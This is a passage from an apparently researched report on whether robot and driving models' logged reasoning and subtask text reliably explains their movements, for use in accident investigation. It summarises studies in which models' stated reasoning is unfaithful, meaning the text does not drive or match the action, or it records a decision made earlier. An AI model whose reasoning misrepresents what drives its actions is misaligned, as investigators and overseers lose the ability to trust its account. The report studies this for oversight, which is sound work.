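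In a kitchen, "pick up the mug" could therefore send the arm to the mug's usual spot and into whatever stood there. An investigator might mistake this for poor aim, and the size of the error is only a weak clue to the cause. In a separate test, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, but only 24 per cent of those that had moved more than 30. To confirm that the arm went to a position learned in training, an investigator would need the training demonstrations, which the manufacturer holds.

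π0.5 had information about the moved object's position even when the arm went elsewhere. When the network processed the object's name, it drew heavily on the part of the image where the object now stood. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the action. Under a stricter count, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route from words to action raised it to 64. The same words were pulling the arm towards both the object's current position and its old one.

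Their remedy strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one, without any new training. Across the ten tasks in LIBERO's Object group, with the requested objects moved, it raised the share of runs in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original benchmark fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. Fang and colleagues' method did less well when objects had moved, because amplifying the effect of the whole instruction can also strengthen the tendency to reach for the old position. With their method, π0.5 reached for the moved soup can in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21.

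### Text that lags or runs ahead

A recorded subtask can match the movement when the model writes it but be out of date a moment later. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a hierarchical robot whose high-level model supplies a new subtask about once a second. The low-level policy runs about 30 times a second using the latest subtask available, and if the high-level model is slow or fails, the arm keeps following the old one. If the breakfast robot grasps the plate a tenth of a second after an update, the log will still show "pick up the plate" for the next 27 or so control steps.

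Reasoning chains can also be out of date. According to *Physical AI*, the original embodied chain-of-thought model updates its actions at every step but reuses its high-level reasoning for five steps, so the plan in the log may describe the scene as it was several steps earlier.

Some text is recorded after the movement has begun, by design. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that, on tasks requiring memory, writes its notes while the arm is carrying out an action chunk. Each note becomes an input to the next chunk, so it cannot have influenced the movement logged beside it. An investigator who assumed that text always comes before action would match the note to the wrong movement.

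The recorded text gets ahead of the robot's movements when the robot treats a step as finished too early. *SeqVLA* (2025) describes a policy that outputs, with each action chunk, the probability that the current subtask should continue. If this probability falls below 0.2, the arm stops, returns to its starting pose and begins the next subtask. With the cut-off at 0.1, the policy rarely stopped when it should have, and when the cut-off was too high, it often stopped early. Any cut-off trades one error against the other, so the recorder should store both the probability and the cut-off.

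*Green-VLA* (2026) adds a second check. When the policy's estimated probability that a subtask is over exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.98, a separate VLM checks whether the subtask is complete. If the VLM finds it incomplete, the planner revises the subtask and tries again. If the log held both outputs, an investigator could see whether the VLM had wrongly confirmed the policy's estimate or the robot had moved on without the check.

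The system in *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan household tasks and is not a VLA. It lists the conditions that a finished step should meet, such as "the mug is hot", and moves on only when the evidence supports every one. The paper reports that this raised the success rate by 12.94 per cent and cut interactions with the environment by 32.3 per cent. If a robot logged its judgement on each condition, an investigator could see which one it had wrongly accepted.

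Sometimes the text and the movement match but are both wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* includes a task of packing a fast-food order. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the fries came next once one burger remained. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries. If a high-level model made the same error, the log would read "pack the fries" and the arm would do so. Investigators would need the camera images and the original order to see that the robot had missed a step.

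### Finding each mismatch in a log

Text alone reveals none of these errors reliably. With images and joint data, an investigator can find most of them.

| Mismatch | Breakfast example | Best evidence in the log | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The line reads "pick up the plate" and the gripper closes on the mug | Camera image as the gripper closes | The arm blocks the camera |
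| Right object, failed motion | The gripper closes on the plate and drops it | Gripper opening and force, with images | A weak grip that slips later, out of view |
| Text behind the movement | The line still reads "pick up the plate" when the plate is in the sink | Time the model wrote the line, and the link from the line to each action chunk | Clocks that disagree |
| Step marked finished too early | The line reads "pick up the spoon" and the plate is still on the table | Image and gripper opening when the line changed | The plate is outside the picture |

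Joint data give the gripper's position, so an investigator could apply Zhang and colleagues' measure to a real log by finding where the gripper first closed and comparing that point with the objects in the image. The measure doesn't cover accidents in which the gripper hits an object without closing on it. This happened with the mug in the breakfast case, where the investigator would have to infer the target from the arm's path.

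Lag is the easiest mismatch to misread. If the log shows only when the recorder received each line, an investigator can't tell whether the arm failed to follow its instruction or the text beside the movement was left over from an earlier one. Investigators should rule out lag before considering what the mismatch implies about fault.

### Rates outside the laboratory

None of these studies gives a mismatch rate for robots in ordinary use. Almost all the runs were in simulation, and the tests on real robot arms were small. Many of the researchers also tried to provoke failures by moving objects or by asking for something rarely paired with the scene in the training data. The failure rate therefore ranged from under a tenth of runs on familiar tasks to nearly all runs when objects had moved.

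The rate in a home could fall anywhere in that range. People leave their mugs in different places every day, which makes a kitchen more like the altered scenes than the original benchmark. But a high-level model chooses subtasks from what the cameras show, so its instructions should seldom be as unexpected as the researchers'.

A manufacturer could estimate the mismatch rate by randomly sampling subtasks from robots in normal use and having people compare the text with the images. If the true rate were 8 per cent, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within two percentage points. An investigator would need the mismatch rate to interpret a single accident, because if one subtask in twelve has a harmless mismatch, finding one just before an injury is weak evidence that it caused the injury.

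## Does the recorded text cause the movement?

A robot's movements could match its recorded text perfectly even if the meaning of the text had no effect on them. ORION, a driving VLA, comes close to this. It writes a description of the scene, a list of the important objects and a driving decision, and then plans a path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed changes described in ORION's text with those it made in a simulator. The two agreed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. ORION was more consistent than the other two models tested.

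They then ran an intervention test, in which they edited the text, kept the other inputs fixed and checked whether the action changed. They took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. At 82 per cent of steps the planned path became shorter, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the passage's words, which destroyed its meaning, had almost the same effect (0.43 metres). Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres). The researchers also wrote several passages themselves, and the only one that made the car brake more than usual was an instruction to accelerate.

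ORION's text therefore affected the car, but not through its meaning. The text and the driving agreed because both responded to the same images.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues contrast faithful reasoning with functional reasoning, which only has to improve performance. OpenVLA succeeded more often with reasoning chains, which shows that the chains were functional but not that they were faithful. Training a network to describe a scene could improve how it represents the scene, even if its action step didn't use the description.

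Their definition of faithfulness uses an intervention. Suppose a model writes a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a manoeuvre *z*₃, and then produces an action *a* from the observation *o*. If someone replaces the manoeuvre with a different one, *z*′₃, a faithful policy satisfies

p(*a* | do(*z*₃ = *z*′₃), *o*, *z*₁, *z*₂) = p(*a* | *z*′₃)

The "do" means someone sets the text from outside instead of letting the model write it. The right side contains no *o*, so the images cannot affect the action once the manoeuvre is fixed. If the new text reads "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the road ahead had made the model write "lane keeping". When someone replaces an earlier piece, the model rewrites the later pieces from the replacement, and the action must depend only on the result.

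Any VLA that needs images to find a mug fails this strict condition. Most experiments test a weaker condition, that changing the meaning of the text changes the action to match.

Because interventions are hard to use in training, Foutter and colleagues also propose a score that needs only the record of what the model saw, wrote and did. A checker compares five pairs of items and gives each pair 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not. The score for a record τ is the product:

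F(τ) = R(*o*, *z*₁) · R(*z*₁, *z*₂) · R(*z*₂, *z*₃) · R(*z*₃, *a*) · R(*z*₂, *a*)

For the breakfast robot, the checker would test whether the scene description fits the image and supports the justification, whether the justification supports the subtask, and whether the movement fits both the subtask and the justification. If any of these checks fails, the score is 0.

Foutter and colleagues argue that a score of 1 is necessary for faithfulness. If a policy met the strict condition, each item would come only from the one before it, so a perfect checker would find every pair consistent. But a score of 1 is not sufficient, because a policy that computed its movement from the image alone could still pass all five checks.

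The argument for necessity assumes that text which controls an action also agrees with it in meaning. ORION shows that text can control an action without agreeing with it, since the repeated word "depicts" slowed the car. The robot arm in the previous section, which had learned "red" as a cue to move down, is another example. A failed check rules out faithfulness but does not prove that the text had no influence on the movement.

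### Training a car to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues studied Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from Nvidia that write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" before planning a path. They compared a version trained only on demonstrations with one also trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is adjusted to favour those that score well. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the expert driver's.

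Sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where the reasoning had improved, as expected if the reasoning determined the driving. But it also improved where neither text fitted the scene, and where the older version's text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. Splitting 200 scenes into so many categories leaves few in each, and comparing two models can't show whether either one used its text.

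They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to rate the five pairs, and used its ratings as a reward to train their own driving model. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, a country not in the training data.

| Training | Average path error | Records that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| With a reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
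| With a reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| With Pinocchio's reward | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. However, Google's Gemini model labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain in consistency may come from the model learning to match Gemini's judgments.

In a further test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. Because adding hazards changed the image, which feeds both the text and the path, the test does not show whether Pinocchio's training gave the text more control over the car.

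### Three answers for one driving model

Nguyen and colleagues edited Alpamayo 1.5's text directly. On an empty simulated road, text about a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Unlike ORION, the model responded to the text's meaning. When the researchers inserted text about a stopped vehicle at every step, the car was 20 metres behind its usual position after six seconds.

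Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text it had stopped for every obstacle, so the false text could override the images when the obstacle was less conspicuous. Nvidia had trained Alpamayo on real footage. Nguyen and colleagues expect that the unfamiliar simulator images increased its reliance on text, and they treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

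In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real driving in the format that Alpamayo expects. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, they measured how far each edit to the reasoning text moved the planned path and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Edits that changed the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did.

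Yet when Alpamayo's own text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The path of AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but deleting its text moved the path more than changing the text's meaning did. Counting matches would therefore make AutoVLA's text look like better evidence, even though the meaning of Alpamayo's text had more influence on the path. The count of 71 may understate how often Alpamayo's path agreed with its text, because many of its statements describe a small nudge within the lane, and a bend in the road could carry the end of the path to the other side.

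*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5. Inserting explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration barely changed the path, as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. Differences in scenes and measures may partly explain why studies disagree. A modest average effect can look negligible across ordinary scenes and still cause a crash when a pedestrian is hard to see.

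### Swapping the names of objects

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test on a robot arm. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a reasoning chain, produces a chunk of ten actions and then writes a new chain. They replaced only the names of objects in the instruction, the chain or both, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They then counted how often the robot completed the original task in simulation.

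| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| B | Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| C | Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction and inserted | 59.3% |

Each condition had 600 episodes, 60 for each of ten tasks. C and D used the same wrong instructions and starting positions, and only the chain inserted in D still named the original goal. Inserting it raised success by 47.8 percentage points overall, with gains of 10 to 87 points across all ten tasks. If the chain had only repeated information already available from the image, inserting it would not have changed the success rate.

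Even with the correct chain, success was 38.0 points lower than in condition A. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points because they thought the chain alone largely determined which object the robot went for. The wrong instruction may have continued to influence the arm, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted it.

Condition B, which corrupts only the chain, is closest to an accident in which the owner's request was right and the robot's reasoning was wrong. It lowered the score by 20.8 points. The researchers watched five of these episodes, all from the stove task. In two, the chain named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed. In the other three, the chain named something absent, such as milk, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. Five episodes can only suggest a pattern, but it would matter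 to an investigator if wrong words were most dangerous when they named something within reach.

All these results come from LIBERO-Goal, the group in which the robot cannot tell the task from the image alone. In earlier tests, the same corruption of the chain lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the benchmark's other three groups. In the group of long tasks, for example, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each, so the robot can usually tell from the image what to do. A breakfast table with several plates and mugs is more like LIBERO-Goal, because the robot cannot tell from the image what the owner wants moved.

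Inserting a chain duplicated its start and end markers, and the researchers did not measure how that alone affected success. The duplicates carry no information about the goal, so they could have changed the size of the improvement in D but not caused it. The researchers also did not test a wrong instruction with an empty chain, so some of the 47.8 points may come from removing a wrong chain rather than supplying a right one.

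### Correcting the same robot's reasoning

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with the same policy. The researchers trained a separate model to predict when a chain of reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards correct wording. This raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and of its choices of what to do next from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. But its success rate over 1,509 simulated episodes hardly changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. The steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

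They then replaced the chains in 100 episodes.

| Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Wrong objects | 87% |
| Wrong statement about what the gripper holds | 87% |
| Wrong positions | 88% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences from the model's own chain was statistically significant. The edits did change the gripper command from the original run in 19 to 27 per cent of edited chunks, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the text. Swapping "grasp" for "release" changed 18.8 per cent of gripper commands, fewer than gibberish did.

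The robot's unedited text also predicted its gripper movements poorly. When a chain mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved in the matching direction during the next chunk 9.0 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 76.1 per cent, they moved two millimetres or less. The 76.1 per cent figure probably overstates the problem, because the chain may say "grasp the mug" while the arm is still moving towards it. This delay less easily explains the movements in the opposite direction. When the text said to release an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

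The same steering method did help Alpamayo 1.5. Correct reasoning rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, and the collision rate in 300 difficult driving clips fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. This supports the studies that found that Alpamayo's text influences its driving.

### How far the DeepThinkVLA results conflict

The 47.8-point improvement is consistent with Karnik and colleagues' result, because they always gave the robot the correct instruction. A chain that repeats a correct instruction adds little, so the robot can succeed without it. But when the instruction is wrong, the chain may be the only text that states the right goal.

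In both papers, the names of objects seem to have more influence on this model than the rest of the chain. Trinh and colleagues also corrupted the chain in other ways, including shuffling its sentences and reversing its direction words, and all of these did less damage than swapping objects. Karnik and colleagues found no clear effect from changing statements about positions or grasping.

The two studies do conflict on what happens when the instruction is correct but the chain contains wrong object names. Trinh and colleagues found a loss of 20.8 points, while Karnik and colleagues found a gain of 1 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain. The choice of tasks could explain much of this difference. If the 100 episodes were spread evenly over the four LIBERO groups, Trinh and colleagues' earlier figures would predict an average loss of about 8 points,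 which is much closer to Karnik and colleagues' result but still outside the interval.

Other differences could account for the rest. Karnik and colleagues tested a version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning, and they edited a chain only when it made a claim of the type they were targeting. Their main steering test also used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the benchmark's lighting and textures and adds distracting objects. Settling the matter would require running both sets of edits on the same model version and tasks.

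The two papers also measure different things. Task success can stay the same while the robot takes a different and more dangerous route. A count of changed gripper commands includes changes caused by any disturbance, even gibberish. For investigating an accident, the most useful measure would be whether the arm moved towards the object named in the edited text. Neither paper reports this across all its episodes.

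### Commands to a low-level policy

Both DeepThinkVLA studies examine reasoning chains, which the model reads alongside the instruction. A low-level policy like Hi Robot's receives only the subtask text as its instruction, so the closest evidence comes from experiments that change the instruction. In Trinh and colleagues' condition C, where both the instruction and the reasoning chain named the wrong objects, success fell from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent.

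In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked connections inside the network to examine how an instruction reaches the movement. When they stopped π0.5's action step from reading the instruction directly, success on three of the four LIBERO groups hardly changed, and on LIBERO-Goal it was 96.5 per cent instead of 96.0. When they instead stopped the words and the image from influencing each other at an earlier stage, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 11.5 per cent. The words therefore affected the movement mainly by changing how the network processed the image. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every task when its action step could not read the words.

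An engineer who blocked only the direct connection between π0.5's text and its movement might wrongly conclude that the text had no effect. Editing the text avoids this mistake because the change can affect the movement by any route.

### Faster robots and weaker links

Writing a chain of reasoning before every movement is slow. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sped up embodied chain-of-thought by reusing text from the previous step. In an asynchronous version, the robot moves without waiting for new text, which the model updates in the background. In simulation, the average time per step fell from 5.0 seconds to 2.2 with reuse, and to 0.7 in the asynchronous version.

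To find out whether the text still mattered, they interrupted the model after each piece of reasoning and made it choose an action immediately. If *A* is the action after the full chain and *A*ᵢ the action after only the first *i* pieces, their score is

AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁

This score adds up the differences between the two actions across all the numbers in an action. A large score means that the rest of the chain changed the action. The asynchronous version generally scored lower than the original, probably because its text lagged further behind the movement, but its success rate was higher, at 77.5 per cent compared with 70.3. A manufacturer could therefore release an update that made a robot faster and more successful but made its log weaker evidence, and measuring task success would not reveal the change.

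The score measures whether further text changed the action, but not whether the action changed in the direction the text described. The score was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, so the action without a chain was close to the action with a complete one. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because they started from OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. Some of the higher scores partway through a chain may only show that an unfinished chain confuses the model.

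### When language models settle on an action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small grid drawn in text, with a key to collect and a door to unlock. They took the reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another that called for a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move.

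The text could therefore control the action, but it was a poor record of when the model had decided. The researchers asked for a move at intermediate points in the reasoning and found that the model's preference typically stopped changing about halfway through. The text explicitly announced a move in 753 decisions, and in all but about one of these the preference had settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

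The model's move was also harder to change when the model was more confident. The researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the move when the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5 per cent of the time when the probability was 0.95 or more. An intervention test on a robot could likewise give different results at different moments in the same task.

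Editing the text can show that text can change an action, but not that the original sentence produced the decision. If changing "plate" to "mug" sends the breakfast robot's arm to the mug, the low-level policy follows the text commands it receives. The test does not show why the high-level model wrote "plate", and a reason in that model's reasoning chain may have come after the choice.

Some tasks make the text more dependable. Trinh and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and others, who argued that if a language model cannot solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the necessary steps must appear in the text. LIBERO-Goal is a weaker case of the same principle, because the robot could not determine what to do from the image alone.

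### Measuring the robot in question

Faithfulness varies between models, between tasks and between types of claim within one reasoning chain, so an investigator cannot rely on a figure measured on another robot. The manufacturer would have to measure it on the version involved in the accident, in scenes where several actions are plausible, and separately for object names, statements about the gripper and reasons. For the breakfast robot, the manufacturer would place a plate and a mug within reach, change only the noun in the subtask, and count how often the arm changes direction. A high rate would support using the line "pick up the plate" as evidence of the command that guided the arm, but it would not show that the reasoning chain correctly explains why the robot chose the plate.

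## Can an investigator locate the fault from the log?

Fault attribution means deciding which component, or which person's act or omission, led to the harm. Recorded text can help, as can camera images, motor data, witnesses and the layout of the room, but an investigator needs a method for combining them. Winfield and colleagues proposed using why-because analysis, which Peter Ladkin and others had developed for accidents in complex systems of people and machines.

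### Why Rose's robot did not call for help

In a why-because analysis, investigators first establish the facts, including "unevents", things that should have happened but did not. They put the accident at the top of a graph, write its direct causes underneath, and do the same for each cause. Every link has to pass a counterfactual test, under which A is a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A.

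Winfield and colleagues illustrate such an investigation with a fictional case. Rose is an elderly woman whose care robot should call for help if she falls. She falls in her kitchen, but the robot raises no alarm, and a neighbour finds her some time later. The investigators interview everyone involved, inspect the flat and read the robot's ethical black box, which covers the previous 24 hours.

| Finding | Source |
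|---|---|
| Rose climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, and slipped | Rose |
| She was not wearing her fall-alarm bracelet | Interviews and first inspection |
| She was too weak to call out to a robot more than two metres away | Paramedics |
| She had been getting more forgetful | Her doctor |
| A cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant | The cleaner |
| The bracelet and the home's fall sensors reached the robot through a wireless hub | The setting |
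| The robot kept losing its connection to the hub, including when Rose fell | Recorder |
| The robot's camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data | Recorder |
| The robot did not register the fall | Recorder |
| The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection | Recorder |

The graph has two accidents at the top, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The investigators could explain the fall without the recorder, but they needed it to explain the missing alarm because no witness knew that the robot had lost its connection. The log showed only that the sensor data were wrong, and the investigators needed the cleaner's account to work out that disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

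The counterfactual test reduces the importance of some apparent causes. Wearing the forgotten bracelet would not have helped, because its signal also goes through the hub. Undamaged sensors would not have helped either, because the robot could not have raised the alarm without the hub, even if it had detected the fall. The three most urgent recommendations therefore concern communication: giving the robot a backup mobile connection, having it report faults to an engineer instead of to Rose, and letting the hub call for help directly.

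The test can mislead when either of two faults would have been enough to prevent the alarm. Suppose the hub had failed and the robot's battery had also run flat. Repairing only one would not have produced an alarm, so the test would rule out both as causes. Investigators have to look for such pairs and ask what would have happened if neither part had failed.

The robot's spoken requests for help are the closest thing in this case to a VLA's recorded text. They were true and pointed to the main fault, but a conventional program produced them, so they don't show whether a VLA's text would be accurate.

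### A jug, a kettle and eight log entries

In an invented accident, a man who is cooking asks his kitchen robot, which runs a hierarchical VLA, for the water jug. The robot instead lifts a kettle that has just boiled, and the water scalds his arm. The log, shortened here to eight entries, gives positions on the worktop in centimetres.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18:42:07.1 | Speech recogniser | "pass me the water jug" |
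| 18:42:07.9 | High-level model, reasoning chain | "The user wants water. The jug is next to the kettle. Take the jug." |
| 18:42:08.0 | High-level model, subtask sent | "pick up the water jug" |
| 18:42:08.0 | Low-level policy, subtask received | "pick up the water jug" |
| 18:42:08.9 | Low-level policy, action chunk | Move gripper to x = 42.0, y = 18.0 |
| 18:42:09.9 | Joint sensors | Gripper at x = 42.1, y = 18.2 |
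| 18:42:10.1 | Gripper | Closed on an object |
| 18:42:11.6 | Force sensor | Sudden drop in weight, safety stop |

The camera images show the kettle's handle at x = 42, y = 18, and the jug's handle 12 centimetres away at y = 30. The text names the right object throughout, but the arm went to the wrong one. The investigator has at least seven explanations to consider.

| Explanation | What to check | Result |
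|---|---|---|
| The man asked for the kettle, or the robot misheard him | Audio recording | He says "water jug" |
| Software or a person altered the text | Subtask as sent and as received, and an outside copy of the log's latest hash | Everything matches |
| The high-level model made the wrong plan | Subtask compared with the request | The subtask names the jug |
| A controller or the hardware failed | Commanded and measured positions, and the image as the gripper closed | They agree to within about 2 millimetres |
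| The low-level policy misread the scene and took the kettle for the jug | Reruns with different text or with the objects moved | Unknown |
| The low-level policy ignored the text | Reruns with different text | Unknown |
| The low-level policy aimed at the jug and missed | Where repeated runs end | Unknown |

The hardware check needs the image as well as the joint data. If a joint sensor had slipped, it could report the commanded position while the gripper was somewhere else. A knocked camera is harder to notice, because it would shift everything in the images the policy received and could cause a sound policy to move the gripper 12 centimetres too far to one side. The investigator can rule this out by checking that fixed objects, such as the edge of the worktop, appear in the same place as in earlier images.

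The correct subtask rules out a wrong plan only because this robot's high-level model passes the plan to its low-level policy as text. In a single model, the plan could still be wrong even if the reasoning chain were correct. The reasoning chain here shows that the high-level model could tell the jug from the kettle, but the low-level policy processes the images itself and may not have been able to.

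Watching the movement will not show which of the three open explanations is right, because the gripper goes to the kettle in all three. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of failed robot runs, sorts failures into bad planning, bad execution and indeterminate. Its rules state that these labels describe behaviour and do not establish causes inside the policy. *PACE-Bench* (2026) traced the failures of three VLAs to the first missing stage, such as contact or grasp, but left between 14.5 and 25.7 per cent unclassified.

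### How much weight does the word "jug" deserve?

Before anyone reruns the model, the investigator can estimate how much the logged text should shift the odds between an execution fault, in which the robot was aiming for the jug but the movement went wrong, and a wrong choice of target, in which it was aiming for the kettle. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

Suppose the two faults are equally likely before the investigator reads the text, and that correct text appears in 95 per cent of execution faults. If the text is always faithful, a robot that has chosen the wrong object will usually name the wrong object, so correct text appears in only 5 per cent of wrong-choice cases. With E for an execution fault, W for a wrong choice and T for correct text, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

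P(E | T) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

Now suppose that 30 per cent of texts are unfaithful. An unfaithful text can repeat the request whatever the arm is doing, so assume it names the right object in 90 per cent of wrong-choice cases. The share of wrong-choice cases with correct text is then

P(T | W) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305

and the probability of an execution fault becomes

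P(E | T) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.305) ≈ 0.76

The chance that the robot chose the wrong object rises from one in twenty to about one in four, although the log is identical. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| Share of texts that are unfaithful | Execution fault 20% likely beforehand | 50% likely beforehand | 80% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
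| 0% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 30% | 44% | 76% | 93% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| 100% | 21% | 51% | 81% |

When every text is unfaithful, reading it barely changes the investigator's odds on where the fault lies. The starting odds matter just as much, and they vary widely even for one model. *APT* (2026) tested π0.5 on a chained task, and it failed all 20 trials. Every failure involved language. In 12 trials it did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment, and in 8 it got the target wrong. In *PACE-Bench*, π0.5 failed ten times: three at the grasp, five while placing or inserting the object, and two unclassified. An investigator's starting odds would be nearly opposite depending on which test was more like the man's kitchen.

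The 5 per cent figure is also optimistic, because even faithful text would read "jug" if the policy and the high-level model both mistook the kettle for a jug. If such shared errors raised the figure to 30 per cent, the probability of an execution fault would be only 76 per cent, even with text that was always faithful.

The log contains the word "jug" in the reasoning chain, in the subtask as sent and in the subtask as received. Together these should carry little more weight than one piece of evidence, because the high-level model wrote the first two together and the third is a copy of the second. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence would wrongly raise the 76 per cent to 97 per cent.

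Physical evidence can outweigh all of them. The gripper closed squarely on the kettle's handle, not somewhere between the two objects. Suppose that happens in 80 per cent of wrong-choice cases and, by chance, in 5 per cent of execution faults. If this evidence is independent of the text for a given type of fault, the probability of an execution fault falls from 76 to about 16 per cent.

### Running the moment again with other words

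In Rose's case, the investigators could only reason about what would have happened otherwise. With a VLA, investigators can test some of these alternatives by running an intervention test on the inputs saved from the accident, changing only the subtask and noting where the new action chunk would take the gripper. The three open explanations predict different results for this test.

| Subtask text | If the policy ignores text | If it takes the kettle for the jug | If its aim is poor |
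|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the water jug" | Kettle | Kettle | Scattered around the jug |
| "pick up the cup" | Kettle | Cup | Scattered around the cup |
| "pick up the kettle" | Kettle | Perhaps the jug | Scattered around the kettle |

The cup has to be within reach in the original images, or a policy that follows text would have no sensible action to take. Rewording the original instruction, for example to "grab the jug of water", is a useful control because it keeps the meaning the same.

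Real results will be less clear. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials. When the robot was given the instruction it had been trained on in that scene, its grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. When it was given a different instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the familiar one. With no instruction, most still centred on the familiar object. An investigator who made the same kind of map for the kitchen might find that the word "jug" influenced where the robot reached, but less than its habit of reaching for kettles did.

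As the tests on ORION showed, a change in the movement does not prove that the policy followed the new text. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences generally changed a policy's predicted actions more than naming a different object in the scene did. The policies responded to language, and the named target could be recovered from their internal activity, but they failed to direct the robot to it. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) diagnosed a robot policy by swapping prompts and found that "left" moved the arm diagonally. In another case, rewording the instruction did not move the arm at all, even when the new wording named a green block. The investigator therefore has to record the direction of each change as well as its size.

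A robot's actions may not follow its plan, even when the robot is designed to use one. Xie and colleagues designed a hierarchical VLA in which a high-level model supplied target positions, but they found that these positions had almost no influence on the final action because the image and language signals outweighed them.

#### Random sampling and changed versions

Many policies start each action chunk from random numbers, so a single rerun can mislead. Suppose the policy goes for the kettle 60 per cent of the time whatever the text. A single rerun with "pick up the cup" then has a 40 per cent chance of going elsewhere, and the investigator could wrongly credit the new words. If the recorder saved the random numbers, the investigator can use them for both texts, so they can't explain a difference between those two runs. To learn how the policy usually behaves, the investigator needs many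 runs with different random numbers. With 50 runs for each text, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could still be chance.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built this comparison into a test for software agents. They took failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office and had an AI model choose a step and correct the agent's action there. They then restored the exact state before that step, substituted the correction, and let the agent continue on its own five times. As a placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. The success rate with the best model's corrections was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the placebo. The software had first checked that replaying the recorded actions reproduced every observation exactly. Such exact replay would not be possible in a real kitchen.

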